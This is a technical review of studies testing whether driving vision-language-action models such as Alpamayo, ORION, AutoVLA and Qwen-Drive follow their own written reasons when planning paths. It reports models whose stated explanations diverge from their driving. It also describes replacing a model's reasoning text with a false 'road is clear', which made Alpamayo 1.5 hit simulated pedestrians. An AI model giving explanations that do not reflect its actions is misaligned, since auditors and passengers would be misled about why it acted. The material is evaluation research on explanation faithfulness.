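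Large pretrained models need labels too. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tested a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, on SDD-OIA. Fine-tuning on concept labels raised its concept accuracy from 0% to 37% on the test images, and to 32% on images from a different distribution.

Even when every concept is labelled, the labels don't determine which concepts the action layer uses. If two concepts nearly always occur together, the layer can learn to use either one. Bortolotti and colleagues showed this with a model that had to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, with some orders of even and odd digits missing from the training data. With all concepts labelled, the model scored 0.97 on familiar combinations but only 0.40 on the missing ones. Also training the action layer directly on correct concepts and their answers raised the score on the missing combinations to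 0.97.

In the same way, the action layer of a driving model could learn to use only the braking car ahead while the screen correctly shows "red light". An engineer can check for this by setting the "red light" score to 0 and recomputing the action, without editing any image.

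## Do models that write a reason before driving do what they say?

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) write text first, then plan a path from both that text and the camera images. Using the images lets them avoid the concept bottleneck's trouble with path planning. NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) presents the texts of the company's Alpamayo 1.5 model as explanations that improve safety auditing.

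Several teams have tested this claim by comparing what VLAs write with how they drive. Most measured only whether the two agree, which can show that a text is unfaithful but not that it is faithful.

### How the text can affect the path

Manalu and colleagues tested four published models that connect the text to the path in three ways.

| Model | Text | How it produces the path |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Reasoning in several steps | The language model continues after the text with action tokens |
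| Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 | One sentence with a decision and its cause | A separate decoder uses the language model's internal states |
| ORION | Several rounds of questions and answers | A separate planner uses a single planning token |

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. AutoVLA's vocabulary also includes action tokens, which stand for short pieces of movement. After writing its reasoning, the model outputs a series of action tokens that make up the path. Each one can depend on everything before it, including the images, the driving instructions and the reasoning, though the model may have learned to ignore the reasoning.

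NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a sequence of images, recent motion, reasoning and path, in which each part depends on the parts before it. A diffusion decoder produces the path by turning random noise, over several steps, into a smooth trajectory of 64 points covering 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA now calls this model *Alpamayo 1* on its research page. Alpamayo 1.5 has the same architecture, but NVIDIA also trained it with reinforcement learning, which it did not use for the released Alpamayo-R1, according to Manalu and colleagues.

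The decoder uses the language model's internal state for each word, which the model computes from that word and everything before it, including the images. The state for "pedestrian" can therefore contain the pedestrian's distance, or even information about the brake lights of the car ahead. The path may depend on that state without depending on what the sentence means to a passenger.

ORION's planner receives the internal state of one special token instead of the written text. This state can include the decision from the language model's answers, but it can also carry information from the images without that decision.

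### Does the car go to the side named in the text?

Manalu and colleagues collected scenes in which a model's unedited text called for a move to the left or right, then checked which side the planned path ended on. The scenes came from DriveLM and from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's collection of recorded drives.

| Model and scenes | Scenes with a stated side | Path ended on that side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
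| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 202 | 187 | 92.6% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 74 | 66 | 89.2% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 121 | 59 | 48.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 155 | 71 | 45.8% |

ORION named a side too rarely to support a conclusion. Both Alpamayo models did no better than chance, which is about 50%. The median endpoints of "left" and "right" paths were 7.06 metres apart for AutoVLA on DriveLM, 0.27 metres for Alpamayo-R1 and 0.01 metres for Alpamayo 1.5.

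#### Bends in the road

The endpoint may be a poor measure of what the car did. The Alpamayo texts that Manalu and colleagues print are about nudges, which are small sideways moves to get past an obstacle. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s on a road that bends gently to the right with a radius of 1,000 metres. In 6.4 seconds it covers 96 metres, and just following the lane takes it

$$\frac{96^2}{2 \times 1000} \approx 4.6 \text{ metres}$$

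to the right of where it would be on a straight road. If it also nudges 1 metre to the left around a truck, it ends up 3.6 metres to the right, and the test counts this as a contradiction. Roads bend both ways, so a model that made every nudge it announced could still score close to 50%.

Bends in the road explain the medians less well. If the model nudged 1 metre to the stated side each time, and bends were equally common in both directions, the medians should be about 2 metres apart. However, a car that has passed a truck often returns to the middle of its lane within 6.4 seconds, so its endpoint doesn't show the nudge. The Alpamayo results could come from paths that don't depend on the text or from nudges that the endpoint doesn't capture. Manalu and colleagues don't report a correction for the shape of the road.

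AutoVLA may have had an easier test. It receives driving instructions, and an instruction to turn left could lead it to write "left" and steer left even if the text had no effect on the steering. A turn at a junction also moves the car much further sideways than a nudge, so a bend in the road would rarely hide it. The high agreement between AutoVLA's text and path isn't evidence that the text affects the path, and the path changed little when Manalu and colleagues edited the content of the text.

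A tester could rule out the effect of the road by running one scene many times with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a language model's partly random choice of words, so changing it can produce a different text for the same images. The tester would compare the paths from runs where the model writes "nudge left" with those from runs where it writes "nudge right". The road is the same in every run, so its shape can't explain a difference between the two groups.

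#### A perfect score for the same model

*Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) reports that Alpamayo-R1's path matched its text in 100% of cases when the text was about keeping the lane or nudging. That is far higher than the 48.8% in the direction test, but only the nudges are comparable, because keeping the lane doesn't involve a choice of side. The paper doesn't give its rule for what counts as a nudge. If the rule accepts any small sideways movement, a nudge to the wrong side would count as a match.

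There may also have been very few nudges. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) lists only 7 nudges to the right among 1,996 clips from PhysicalAI-AV. At that rate, the 300 runs by Mayumu and colleagues would include about one nudge to the right. A perfect score on so few cases would be weak evidence about the direction of Alpamayo-R1's nudges.

### Does the text match the scene and the manoeuvre?

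Mayumu and colleagues ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 clips. They report an overall fidelity of 42.5%, the average of its scores for objects (35.3%) and actions (49.6%). They conclude that the model's reasoning matches the scene less than half the time.

#### Objects

The object score is the number of objects that the text names correctly, divided by the number that are in the text, in a list of relevant objects, or in both. The list includes every pedestrian up to 30 metres in front of or behind the car and up to 15 metres to either side, even people on the pavement whom the car has already passed.

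Suppose the car slows down for the vehicle ahead while another car is in the next lane and a pedestrian is on the pavement. The explanation "keep distance to the lead vehicle" names one of the three listed objects, so it scores 33%, close to the model's average, even though it could be complete and faithful. An explanation that gave all three objects as reasons would score 100% but be wrong about why the car slowed down. NVIDIA trains the model to link a decision to its causes, so we should expect its explanations to leave out most nearby objects.

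Mayumu and colleagues call the 94 "missed pedestrians" a critical safety blind spot, but the model may have detected a pedestrian and planned a safe path without mentioning the pedestrian. The figure also seems to count runs instead of scenes, because 94 is exactly a third of the 282 runs with object labels. If so, the same pedestrian could be counted three times.

The opposite error, naming an object that the labels don't confirm, occurred 25 times, which Mayumu and colleagues report as a rate of 8.9%. This is closer to what an auditor needs, but the labels cover only cars, people, trailers and trams, so they can't be used to check whether "stop for the red light" is true.

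On average, paths in low-fidelity runs were 2.278 metres from the human driver's, 34.5% further than in high-fidelity runs (1.694 metres). Mayumu and colleagues see this as a sign that fidelity predicts safety. But a busy street is harder to drive through and has more objects for a short text to leave out, so busy scenes could explain both the low fidelity and the larger distance.

#### Actions

Comparing the text with the path gave a mean consistency of 48.3%, with low consistency in 53.3% of runs. The mean is hard to reconcile with the results for single actions, which are 62.1% for stopping, 69.0% for slowing down and 100% for both keeping the lane and nudging, because an average of these four can't be as low as 48.3%. The share of runs with low consistency amounts to 160 of 300, but Mayumu and colleagues count only 78 mismatches. At least 82 runs must therefore have low consistency without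 a counted mismatch, perhaps because their texts contained no action that the rules could check.

The result for stopping is more useful. In 37.9% of cases where the model wrote that it would stop, its path did not end in a stop, defined as a speed below 0.5 m/s. Some proper stops would fail this rule. A car that travels at 15 m/s and brakes steadily at 2 m/s² needs 7.5 seconds to stop. When the path ends at 6.4 seconds, the car is still moving at 2.2 m/s, so this counts as a contradiction even though the car has been braking from the start. A car that keeps its speed after the model writes "stop for the pedestrian" also fails the rule, which is much more serious. The published figures don't separate the two cases.

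*Alpamayo-R1* represents the path by an acceleration and a curvature at each of the 64 steps, so the model can express braking directly. This contradicts Mayumu and colleagues' suggestion that the decoder, though it handles sideways moves well, has no explicit way of setting a speed. Any real mismatch must therefore have another cause.

### What changes when the images are blurred?

Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front camera images, covered 10% of their area with a rectangle, and ran the model again. They sorted the results by whether the text and the path had changed.

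| Text | Path | Their label | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Faithful | 221 | 83.4% |
| Same | Changed | Silent failure | 38 | 14.3% |
| Changed | Same | Reason-only shift | 5 | 1.9% |
| Same | Same | Robust | 1 | 0.4% |

The label "faithful" is too broad. If the blur changed the text from "keep lane" to "stop for the pedestrian" while the path moved to the left, the run would count as faithful even though the new text and the new path don't match.

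The two outputs may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the blur. In 88 of the 100 clips, the three original runs did not all produce the same text, although they differed only in random seed. In each of those clips, at least two of the three pairs of runs had different texts, so between 59% and 88% of all pairs differed without any blur. With blur, the text changed in 226 of 265 runs (85%), which is within that range.

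Mayumu and colleagues don't state whether they used the same seed for the clear and the blurred images, which would have made the comparison fairer. They also report no repeat runs on clear images as a baseline for this test.

The path also varies at random because the decoder starts from noise. Two paths for the same blurred images had an average spread of 0.978 metres. Mayumu and colleagues don't give the distance at which they counted a path as changed, so random variation may account for many of the 97.7% of paths that changed.

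For the same reason, the 14.3% counted as "silent failures" may not all be failures. "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" can correctly describe two paths that lie a metre apart. The same text is a failure if the car follows the vehicle in one run and overtakes it in the other. An auditor who read only the text would then miss the difference.

### A formula that an ignored text also satisfies

Mayumu and colleagues propose a mathematical condition for a perfectly faithful model:

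$$I(R;T \mid X) \approx 0.$$

*R* is the text, *T* is the path and *X* is the model's input. The expression is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the text helps predict the path for someone who already knows the input. They argue that a faithful text comes entirely from the scene and so adds no information to the input.

But the text also adds nothing if it has no influence on the path. Suppose a van is blocking the lane, and the model writes "pass the van" in half of its runs and "wait behind the van" in the other half. The mutual information is the uncertainty about the path before reading the text, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

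$$I(R;T \mid X) = H(T \mid X) - H(T \mid R, X).$$

If the path always follows the text, there is one bit of uncertainty about the path before reading the text and none after, so the result is 1 − 0 = 1. If the car passes the van in half of the runs regardless of the text, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. So a model that acts on its text fails the condition, and one that ignores its text meets it. If the model always writes the same text for a given scene, the result is zero whether or not the path follows the text.

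For a model whose text varies with the seed, a high value would be better evidence that the text affects the path. The images are the same in every run, and the model writes the text before it plans the path. If paths and texts vary together, and the random choices for the path are independent of those for the text, then the path must depend on the text or on the internal states that come with it. Three runs per clip are too few to measure this, but more would be easy to collect from a released model.

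### When the text changes, the path usually moves further

A larger study, *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), avoids the problem with random seeds by using the same seed for the clear and disturbed images. It tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 clips under eight kinds of image disturbance, including noise, fog, darkness and glare. The model's text changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons, or about a third.

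The two paths differed by an average of 21.8 metres when the text changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. Any difference in wording counted as a change, but harmless rewording seems to have been rare, since 98.9% of the changed texts had at least one different action word or reference to an object. For example, a text about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead became one about continuing in the lane because nothing needed attention.

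The deviations are smaller than they sound because Priyadershi and Frtunikj use the L2 norm of the whole trajectory, which is the square root of the summed squared distances at all 64 points. If every point moves by the same distance *d*, the result is √64 × *d* = 8*d*. A deviation of 21.8 metres then corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 metres at each point, and 4.1 metres to about 0.5 metres. Their limit for an unsafe deviation, 5 metres, corresponds to about 0.6 metres. They describe a 5-metre deviation as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speeds, but a steady shift of 0.6 metres usually isn't enough to leave one.

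The ratio of 5.3 doesn't depend on this scaling, so the link between text and path remains. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest using this link for an alarm that goes off when the text changes. With mild noise, the alarm caught 78.7% of deviations above their limit and went off in 4.1% of the other cases. With the heaviest noise, it caught 63.3% and went off in 27.1% of the others. A car on the road has no undisturbed copy of its images to compare with, so the alarm would need another reference, such as the text from a moment earlier.

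#### Two possible causes

The results have at least two possible explanations. Fog could hide the vehicle ahead and so change the text, which could then change the path. Or hiding the vehicle could change the text and the path separately, in which case the path would have moved even if the text had stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the link is a correlation and that neither output necessarily controls the other.

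They also found a correlation of 0.99 between how often each kind of disturbance changed the text and how far it moved the path. This doesn't help choose between the two accounts, because heavy noise would disrupt both outputs more than mild noise in either case. Changes in the text and path are also linked within each kind of disturbance, so the strength of the disturbance can't be the whole explanation. But this link could arise because hard scenes make both outputs unstable.

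A tester could apply Zaman and Srivastava's method for splitting the effect of a hint by keeping the foggy images but inserting the text the model wrote for the clear ones. If the path moved back towards the original, the text would be responsible for at least part of the change.

Darkness is unusual because it changed 39% of the texts but increased the average distance from the human driver's path by only 0.05 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj take this to mean that the text is more fragile than the path. But by their own figures, 51.7% of the paths moved by more than their limit in the dark. The small increase in average distance doesn't show that the paths stayed the same, because a path can move a long way without ending up further from the human driver's, for example from 1 metre too far left to 1 metre too far right.

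#### Driving with and without a text

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also stopped the model from writing its sentence by limiting it to a single token. The average distance from the human driver's path was 2.06 metres with the sentence and 2.33 metres without it, and it was smaller with the sentence in all nine image conditions. This makes the reasoning functional in Foutter and colleagues' sense. The improvement could come from the decision in the sentence or from the extra computation involved in writing it, or the model may do worse without the sentence because text it normally produces is missing. Priyadershi and Frtunikj note that separating these causes would need further controls, such as meaningless text of the same length.

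### Qwen-Drive 1.0 and its unexplained manoeuvres

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, describe a driving model from Alibaba's Qwen team. They acknowledge that its path doesn't always follow its written reason, so the model can explain a manoeuvre that it doesn't make. They don't report how often this happens.

Like the Alpamayo models, Qwen-Drive has a separate decoder that uses the language model's stored states. The written reason is optional, and only 24.2% of the decoder's 2.83 million training samples included one. On NAVSIM, which scores paths for safety, progress and comfort, the version before reinforcement learning scored 88.2 with a reason and 87.8 without. On a Waymo test based on human ratings, it scored 7.78 with a reason and 7.76 without. The model doesn't need the text to plan a reasonable path, although these averages could hide larger effects in some scenes.

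Zhou and colleagues suggest that part of the small gain may come from internal information that the text adds to the decoder's input. If so, the text could improve the path even when the path doesn't follow the text.

Training does little to make the decoder follow a text that is wrong. To produce the reasons, a program first identified the manoeuvre from the recorded future path. A language model then wrote a reason using this manoeuvre as part of its input, and further checks removed texts that didn't fit the path. These texts are rationalizations of human driving, and the decoder learned from examples that had passed these checks.

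During reinforcement learning, Qwen-Drive wrote its own reasons, eight for each scene, and the decoder received a reward for the quality of the path, whether or not the path matched the reason. If the reason was "keep speed" when a pedestrian was crossing, the decoder would earn a higher reward by ignoring it and braking. Braking would be safer, but the passenger would be left with a false explanation.

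Zhou and colleagues also report that when a scene has several causes for action, the model doesn't reliably identify which one should govern the decision. For example, a red light 20 metres ahead may call for gradual braking while a child who appears 5 metres ahead calls for an immediate response. In such scenes, what the car does in the next one or two seconds may not reflect the cause given in the text.

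Their test of the written reasons can't show how often this happens, because it compares the text only with a reference text, not with the path. Qwen-Drive named the right key objects in 65.3% of cases, gave the right decision in 55.6%, and got both right in 41.3%.

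## Does changing the stated reason change the path?

If a driving model uses its text to plan, changing the text should change the path even when the images stay the same. Several teams have tested this by editing the text of trained models. An earlier, less direct study compared models trained with and without written reasons.

### Training with and without reasons

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, Motional's large collection of recorded drives. Each example contains camera images, a written reason, the path the human driver took, and a text, called the "priors", with the car's speed, recent positions and route. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons with access to the driver's future path, so they are rationalizations of human driving.

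They used these examples to train versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model. The table shows results for the first three seconds of driving. Higher scores are better. In the closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along its planned path while other road users repeat their recorded movements.

| What the model was trained with | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
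| Images, priors and reasons | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images and priors | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images, reasons and priors without recent positions | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Images and reasons | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Removing the reasons barely changed the scores, even when the images were removed too. The scores fell sharply without the priors. Song and colleagues propose that such models plan mainly from the priors and that the reasoning is a by-product.

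A model without images can't detect whether a light is red, yet it scored as well as the others. Over three seconds, a car's speed and recent positions are usually enough to predict where it will be. A test that doesn't register the removal of all images is unlikely to register the removal of one sentence about the street.

The comparison also can't show what any one model does, as Manalu and colleagues point out, because each row describes a different model. Suppose the first model slows down because it has written that the car ahead is braking. The second never learned to write reasons, and slows down because its own car's recent positions show that it has already started braking. Both could get the same score even though the first model's text controlled its path. A higher score for the first model wouldn't show that its text controlled its path either, because learning to give reasons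 can improve a network's features without the reasons affecting its actions, as the BDD-OIA networks showed.

Song and colleagues also trained the version with reasons further using reinforcement learning, and its scores fell slightly, to 92.25 and 91.74. They take this as a sign that the disconnect is deeply ingrained, but the training rewarded accurate positions and speeds and the right output format, not whether the path followed the text.

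Song and colleagues then measured attention inside this model. As it output its path, its final layer gave 27% of its attention to the priors, 19% to the written reason and 2% to the images. They conclude that the model plans almost exclusively from the priors, but 19% is not negligible, and the reason received more attention than the priors in the shallow and middle layers. Attention weights also don't show how much the written reason affected the path.

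Song and colleagues' best evidence comes from changing the priors of a trained model. They mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movement, so a car that had come from the left seemed to have come from the right. Both models they tested then planned the opposite manoeuvre. One of them often planned a right turn while giving reasons for a left turn, based on the unchanged images. The text clearly did not control the path in those cases, but they don't report how many there were.

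### Replacing the text of a finished model

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator. It first measured how well each model's text agreed with its driving, then tested whether replacing the text changed the path.

#### Agreement

Each test scene had exactly one thing to react to, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign. Three language models classified each text as calling for the car to speed up, keep its speed or slow down. Nguyen and colleagues used the same three classes for the driving, based on the planned path's speed. Ambiguous cases could belong to two classes, and any overlap counted as agreement. Every metre of road had equal weight, so a long wait at a red light didn't dominate the result. The table shows agreement when the car was 10 to 20 metres from the object.

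| Scene | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | 82% | 100% | 99% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 94% | 59% | 56% |
| Stopped car in the lane | 92% | 64% | 13% |
| Red light | 83% | 84% | 67% |
| Stop sign | 74% | 92% | 100% |

ORION's agreement never fell below 74% across all scenes and distances. The Alpamayo models often did worse close to the target because they braked early, so the car was already moving slowly while the text still called for it to slow down. The models also ran with different control software, which may explain part of the difference.

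ORION's texts were the least accurate about the street. When a pedestrian was in the lane, 50% to 72% of its texts, depending on the distance, mentioned something that wasn't there. In a sample of 126 texts, 14.3% contradicted themselves, compared with less than 0.2% for Alpamayo. Within 10 metres of a red light, ORION gave the right colour in only 54% of the texts that mentioned the light. A passenger who trusted ORION's texts because they matched its driving would often have been misinformed about the road.

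#### The replacement and its control

Nguyen and colleagues replaced the model's own text with different text, which the language model then processed as if it had generated it. They kept the images and random seed the same, so only the new text could change the path.

Removing each model's own text and putting it back shows whether the procedure itself changes the path. In single-step tests, this left Alpamayo's path exactly the same and moved ORION's by less than 2 millimetres. A larger change after replacing the text must therefore come from the new text.

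#### ORION

ORION writes a description of the scene, a list of important objects and a driving decision. Nguyen and colleagues took text that ORION had written when it braked and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty street. The distance ORION planned to travel over the next three seconds fell by 0.437 metres on average.

ORION's text affects its path, but not through what the sentences mean. Shuffling the words within each answer reduced the distance by 0.429 metres, and replacing the whole text with the word "depicts", repeated to the same length, reduced it by 0.846 metres.

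The original text didn't even call for braking. It mentioned a stationary car 30 metres ahead, but its decision was to maintain speed. A larger test with nine seeds on the same street gave similar results:

| Inserted text | Change in planned distance over 3 s |
|---|---|
| Text from a moment when ORION braked | −0.426 m |
| Same words, shuffled | −0.417 m |
| "Depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.818 m |
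| "Depicts", three times in each answer | +0.232 m |
| Pedestrian in the lane, slow down and stop | +0.187 m |
| Red light, slow down and stop | +0.220 m |
| Clear road, accelerate | +0.172 m |

ORION planned to drive further when its own text was replaced with text about a pedestrian blocking the lane. In simulated drives where the car followed each new path, the replacement raised its average speed from 6.45 m/s to 8.17 m/s.

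The number of words may explain part of this. Three repetitions of "depicts" lengthened the path about as much as the short text about the pedestrian, while 150 repetitions shortened it by 3.716 metres. Text length could hide a small effect of the content. But if the number of words affects the path more than a warning about a pedestrian does, the text can't explain the braking.

Unfamiliar images can't be the cause, because ORION's training data came from CARLA. Its high agreement probably arises because the images affect the text and the path separately, as in joint prediction.

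#### Alpamayo 1.5

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. For scenes with empty roads, Nguyen and colleagues inserted sentences about a pedestrian or a stationary car blocking the lane, or about accelerating on a clear road. The table shows how the planned distance over two seconds changed.

| Inserted text | Alpamayo 1.5, city street | Alpamayo 1.5, suburban street | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
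| Stop for the pedestrian | −0.346 m | −0.334 m | −0.043 m |
| Stop for the car | −0.391 m | −0.328 m | −0.066 m |
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.083 m | +0.233 m | +0.051 m |

Every change was in the direction the text called for. For the two braking texts in Alpamayo 1.5, Cohen's *d*, which divides the average change by how much the changes vary, was about −1.0. The average change was therefore about as large as the typical variation. Cohen's *d* measures how consistently the path became shorter, but not whether the car would have stopped.

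The planned braking was in fact very gentle. Constant braking at a rate *a* for a time *t* shortens the distance by ½*at*², so 0.346 metres over two seconds corresponds to

$$a = \frac{2 \times 0.346}{2^2} \approx 0.17\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

A car travelling at 8 m/s would need about 46 seconds to stop at that rate.

In these tests, the car kept following its original path, whatever the new plan was. When it followed the new plans, each slower step affected the next. After 5.9 seconds, it was 14.9 metres behind the original drive with the text about the pedestrian and 20.1 metres behind with the text about the car. The 20.1-metre gap corresponds to steady braking at about 1.2 m/s², which a passenger would notice. The text about a clear road made no clear difference in this test, perhaps because the car was already free to drive at its normal speed.

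The inserted text about a clear road did make a difference on the suburban street. Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck there in all four drives when it generated its own text, which described speed bumps and animals that weren't there. It reached the end every time with the inserted text. The false reasons had evidently helped to keep it from driving on.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the effects in Alpamayo-R1 as three to five times weaker than in Alpamayo 1.5. The distances in the table give a wider range, from 1.6 times weaker for the accelerating text to 8 times weaker for the pedestrian. They attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo 1.5 received, but they also write that it has a stronger language model and more training data, either of which could also have strengthened the link between the stated reason and the path.

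#### A false "road is clear"

Nguyen and colleagues next put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted the text about a clear road at every step. When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote its own text, it stopped in every trial. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car, the false text had no effect.

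They conclude that the text can override the images when an obstacle is hard to see, but not when it is obvious. Four trials per scene are too few to say whether a pedestrian's position in the lane matters. The contrast with the stopped car is clearer, but a car and a pedestrian differ in more than visibility. The model may, for example, have learned in training to brake for a vehicle straight ahead regardless of its text.

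The crashes are good evidence that the text affected the path, because nothing else had changed. They also show that a strong link between the text and the path is risky. If the model mistakenly omits a pedestrian from its text, that error could affect the path just as the inserted sentence did.

### Five edits and a paraphrase

Manalu and colleagues edited the texts of the same three models and of AutoVLA, using images of real streets. They made five kinds of edit:

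- Delete: remove the text.
- Filler: replace it with dots and line breaks of the same length.
- Mistake: have a language model rewrite the decision as a different one, for example "nudge left" for "nudge right".
- Negate: replace the decision with a fixed denial, such as that the path is clear and there is no need to stop.
- Swap: insert a decision from another scene.

The first two test whether the model needs any text, and the other three test whether the content matters.

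As a control for changes in wording alone, Manalu and colleagues also paraphrased each text. For an edit *T* in a scene *s*, they report

$$\Delta_T(s) = D\bigl(a_T(s), a_{\text{self}}(s)\bigr) - D\bigl(a_{\text{para}}(s), a_{\text{self}}(s)\bigr).$$

Here *D* is the distance between two paths, and $a_{\text{self}}$, $a_T$ and $a_{\text{para}}$ are the paths with the original, edited and paraphrased text. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the reported effect is 0.6 metres.

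Subtracting distances can make an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose new wording moves the endpoint 0.3 metres forward and a new meaning moves it 0.4 metres sideways. The endpoint moves 0.5 metres in total, so the formula gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 metres, half the true effect of the new meaning.

The next table shows the average effects as ADE in metres. Manalu and colleagues compare these effects with how far the path moved when they blanked the camera images, which is shown in the last column.

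| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

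Removing the text changed AutoVLA's and ORION's paths more than changing its content did. A rewritten decision moved ORION's path no further than a paraphrase did. This fits the shuffled-word results, even though these images showed real streets. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on both sets of scenes.

Alpamayo-R1's results are harder to interpret. Its path moved by 0.483 metres when a language model rewrote the stated decision, but by only 0.101 metres when a template was used to negate it. A model that reliably followed its stated decision should react to both changes.

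All three changes to the content of the stated reason changed Alpamayo 1.5's path. The largest effect was 0.639 metres, or 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The share was about 23% when measured by FDE, the distance between the paths' endpoints.

Yet deleting the text changed Alpamayo 1.5's path barely more than paraphrasing it did. The images, the car's recent motion and the other inputs were evidently enough to produce nearly the same path. A false text can push the model away from that path, but the text it generates itself usually seems to match what it would have done anyway.

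### "Strongly causal" and "weakly coupled"

Two studies measured Alpamayo 1.5, and their results are closer to each other than their descriptions suggest. Nguyen and colleagues call the model's text "strongly causal", while Manalu and colleagues find the reasoning and driving of the models they tested "weakly coupled".

Nguyen and colleagues measured a change of 0.346 metres after two seconds, while Manalu and colleagues averaged distances over a path of 6.4 seconds. If the gentle braking of 0.17 m/s² continued for 6.4 seconds, the average distance between the two paths would be

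$$\frac{aT^2}{6} = \frac{0.17 \times 6.4^2}{6} \approx 1.2\ \text{metres}.$$

This is about twice the largest effect Manalu and colleagues found. The conversion is rough, but it suggests the two teams disagree more about what to call the effect than about its size. Cohen's *d* can be large for a small but consistent change, and almost any effect of a sentence would look small next to that of blank cameras.

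#### Unfamiliar images

NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on recordings of real driving, so CARLA's computer-generated streets are unfamiliar to them. Nguyen and colleagues expect the models to get less information from such images and rely more on the text, so they treat the size of their effects as an upper limit. The PhysicalAI-AV scenes are in the format Alpamayo was built for, which could explain why Manalu and colleagues found a smaller effect.

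#### How large should the effect be?

Neither yardstick measures how far the path would have moved if the model had fully followed the edited text. That distance depends on the manoeuvre. Suppose an edit changes "nudge right" to "nudge left", and each nudge is 1 metre, so the two paths are at most 2 metres apart. If they are that far apart half of the time and coincide for the rest, the ADE is 1 metre, or about 30% of Alpamayo 1.5's response to blank cameras. An effect of 0.639 metres would then be about 64% of the change expected if the model fully followed the edit.

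Changing "keep speed" to "stop" should have a far larger effect. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s stops after five seconds. The ADE between its path and that of a car that keeps its speed is 13.5 metres over 6.4 seconds, and 0.639 metres is less than 5% of that. Manalu and colleagues don't report separate effects for nudges and stops, so their average could come from a model whose path changes with instructions to nudge but not with instructions to stop, or from one whose path changes a little with every instruction.

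*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) provides a yardstick of this kind, but for changes to the question instead of the model's own reason. Driving models were asked to plan for a changed scene, for example as if a green light had been red, and their paths were compared with a reference path for that scene. Most models either over-reacted or kept the path they had planned for the real scene. Across models, the accuracy of these paths was unrelated to how well the models answered questions about causes.

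Nguyen and colleagues tested only changes in speed, so Alpamayo's text could influence braking even though the side it mentions doesn't predict where the path ends.

Foutter and colleagues' strict standard requires the path to follow the inserted text even when the images favour a different path. Alpamayo 1.5 fails this standard, because inserting "stop for the pedestrian" only slightly shortened the path. But a model that met it would drive into the stopped car whenever its text was wrong. Ignoring a false sentence when the road is clearly visible is good driving, and a model that does so may still use its text when the sentence is true.

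A correct warning doesn't always change the path either. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted pedestrians into images of real streets, at most two seconds ahead of the car. Alpamayo 1.5 and the newer Alpamayo 2 described the danger in their text but mostly failed to act on it.

The deletion result is more relevant to ordinary driving. If Alpamayo 1.5 plans almost the same path without its text, the sentence "stop for the pedestrian" did little to cause the stop. The pedestrian may still have caused the stop through the images, in which case the explanation would name the right object even though the words were not a step in the computation.

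### Tests inside the networks

Replacing the stated reason shows whether it affects the path, but not how. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), Alpamayo's path decoder combines the language model's stored states with its own at every layer. Researchers can therefore look for the parts of the network that connect the text to the path.

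#### Separate parts for writing and planning

In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) wanted to make Alpamayo 1.5 smaller by removing parts that contribute little. (A different Kim led the work on BDD-X.) For each unit in the language model, they estimated how much removing it would affect both the prediction of the next word in the reason and the accuracy of the path.

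The two rankings largely agreed up to layer 21 of 36 (counting from 0) and diverged after that. The path's greater use of image information doesn't fully explain the divergence, because the rankings still differed in much of the network when Kim and colleagues counted only the computation at the words of the reason. The model seems to process the same words in partly different ways for writing and for planning.

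The path could still depend on the text. One unit can help choose the next word without storing anything for the decoder, while a different unit stores the decision that the decoder uses.

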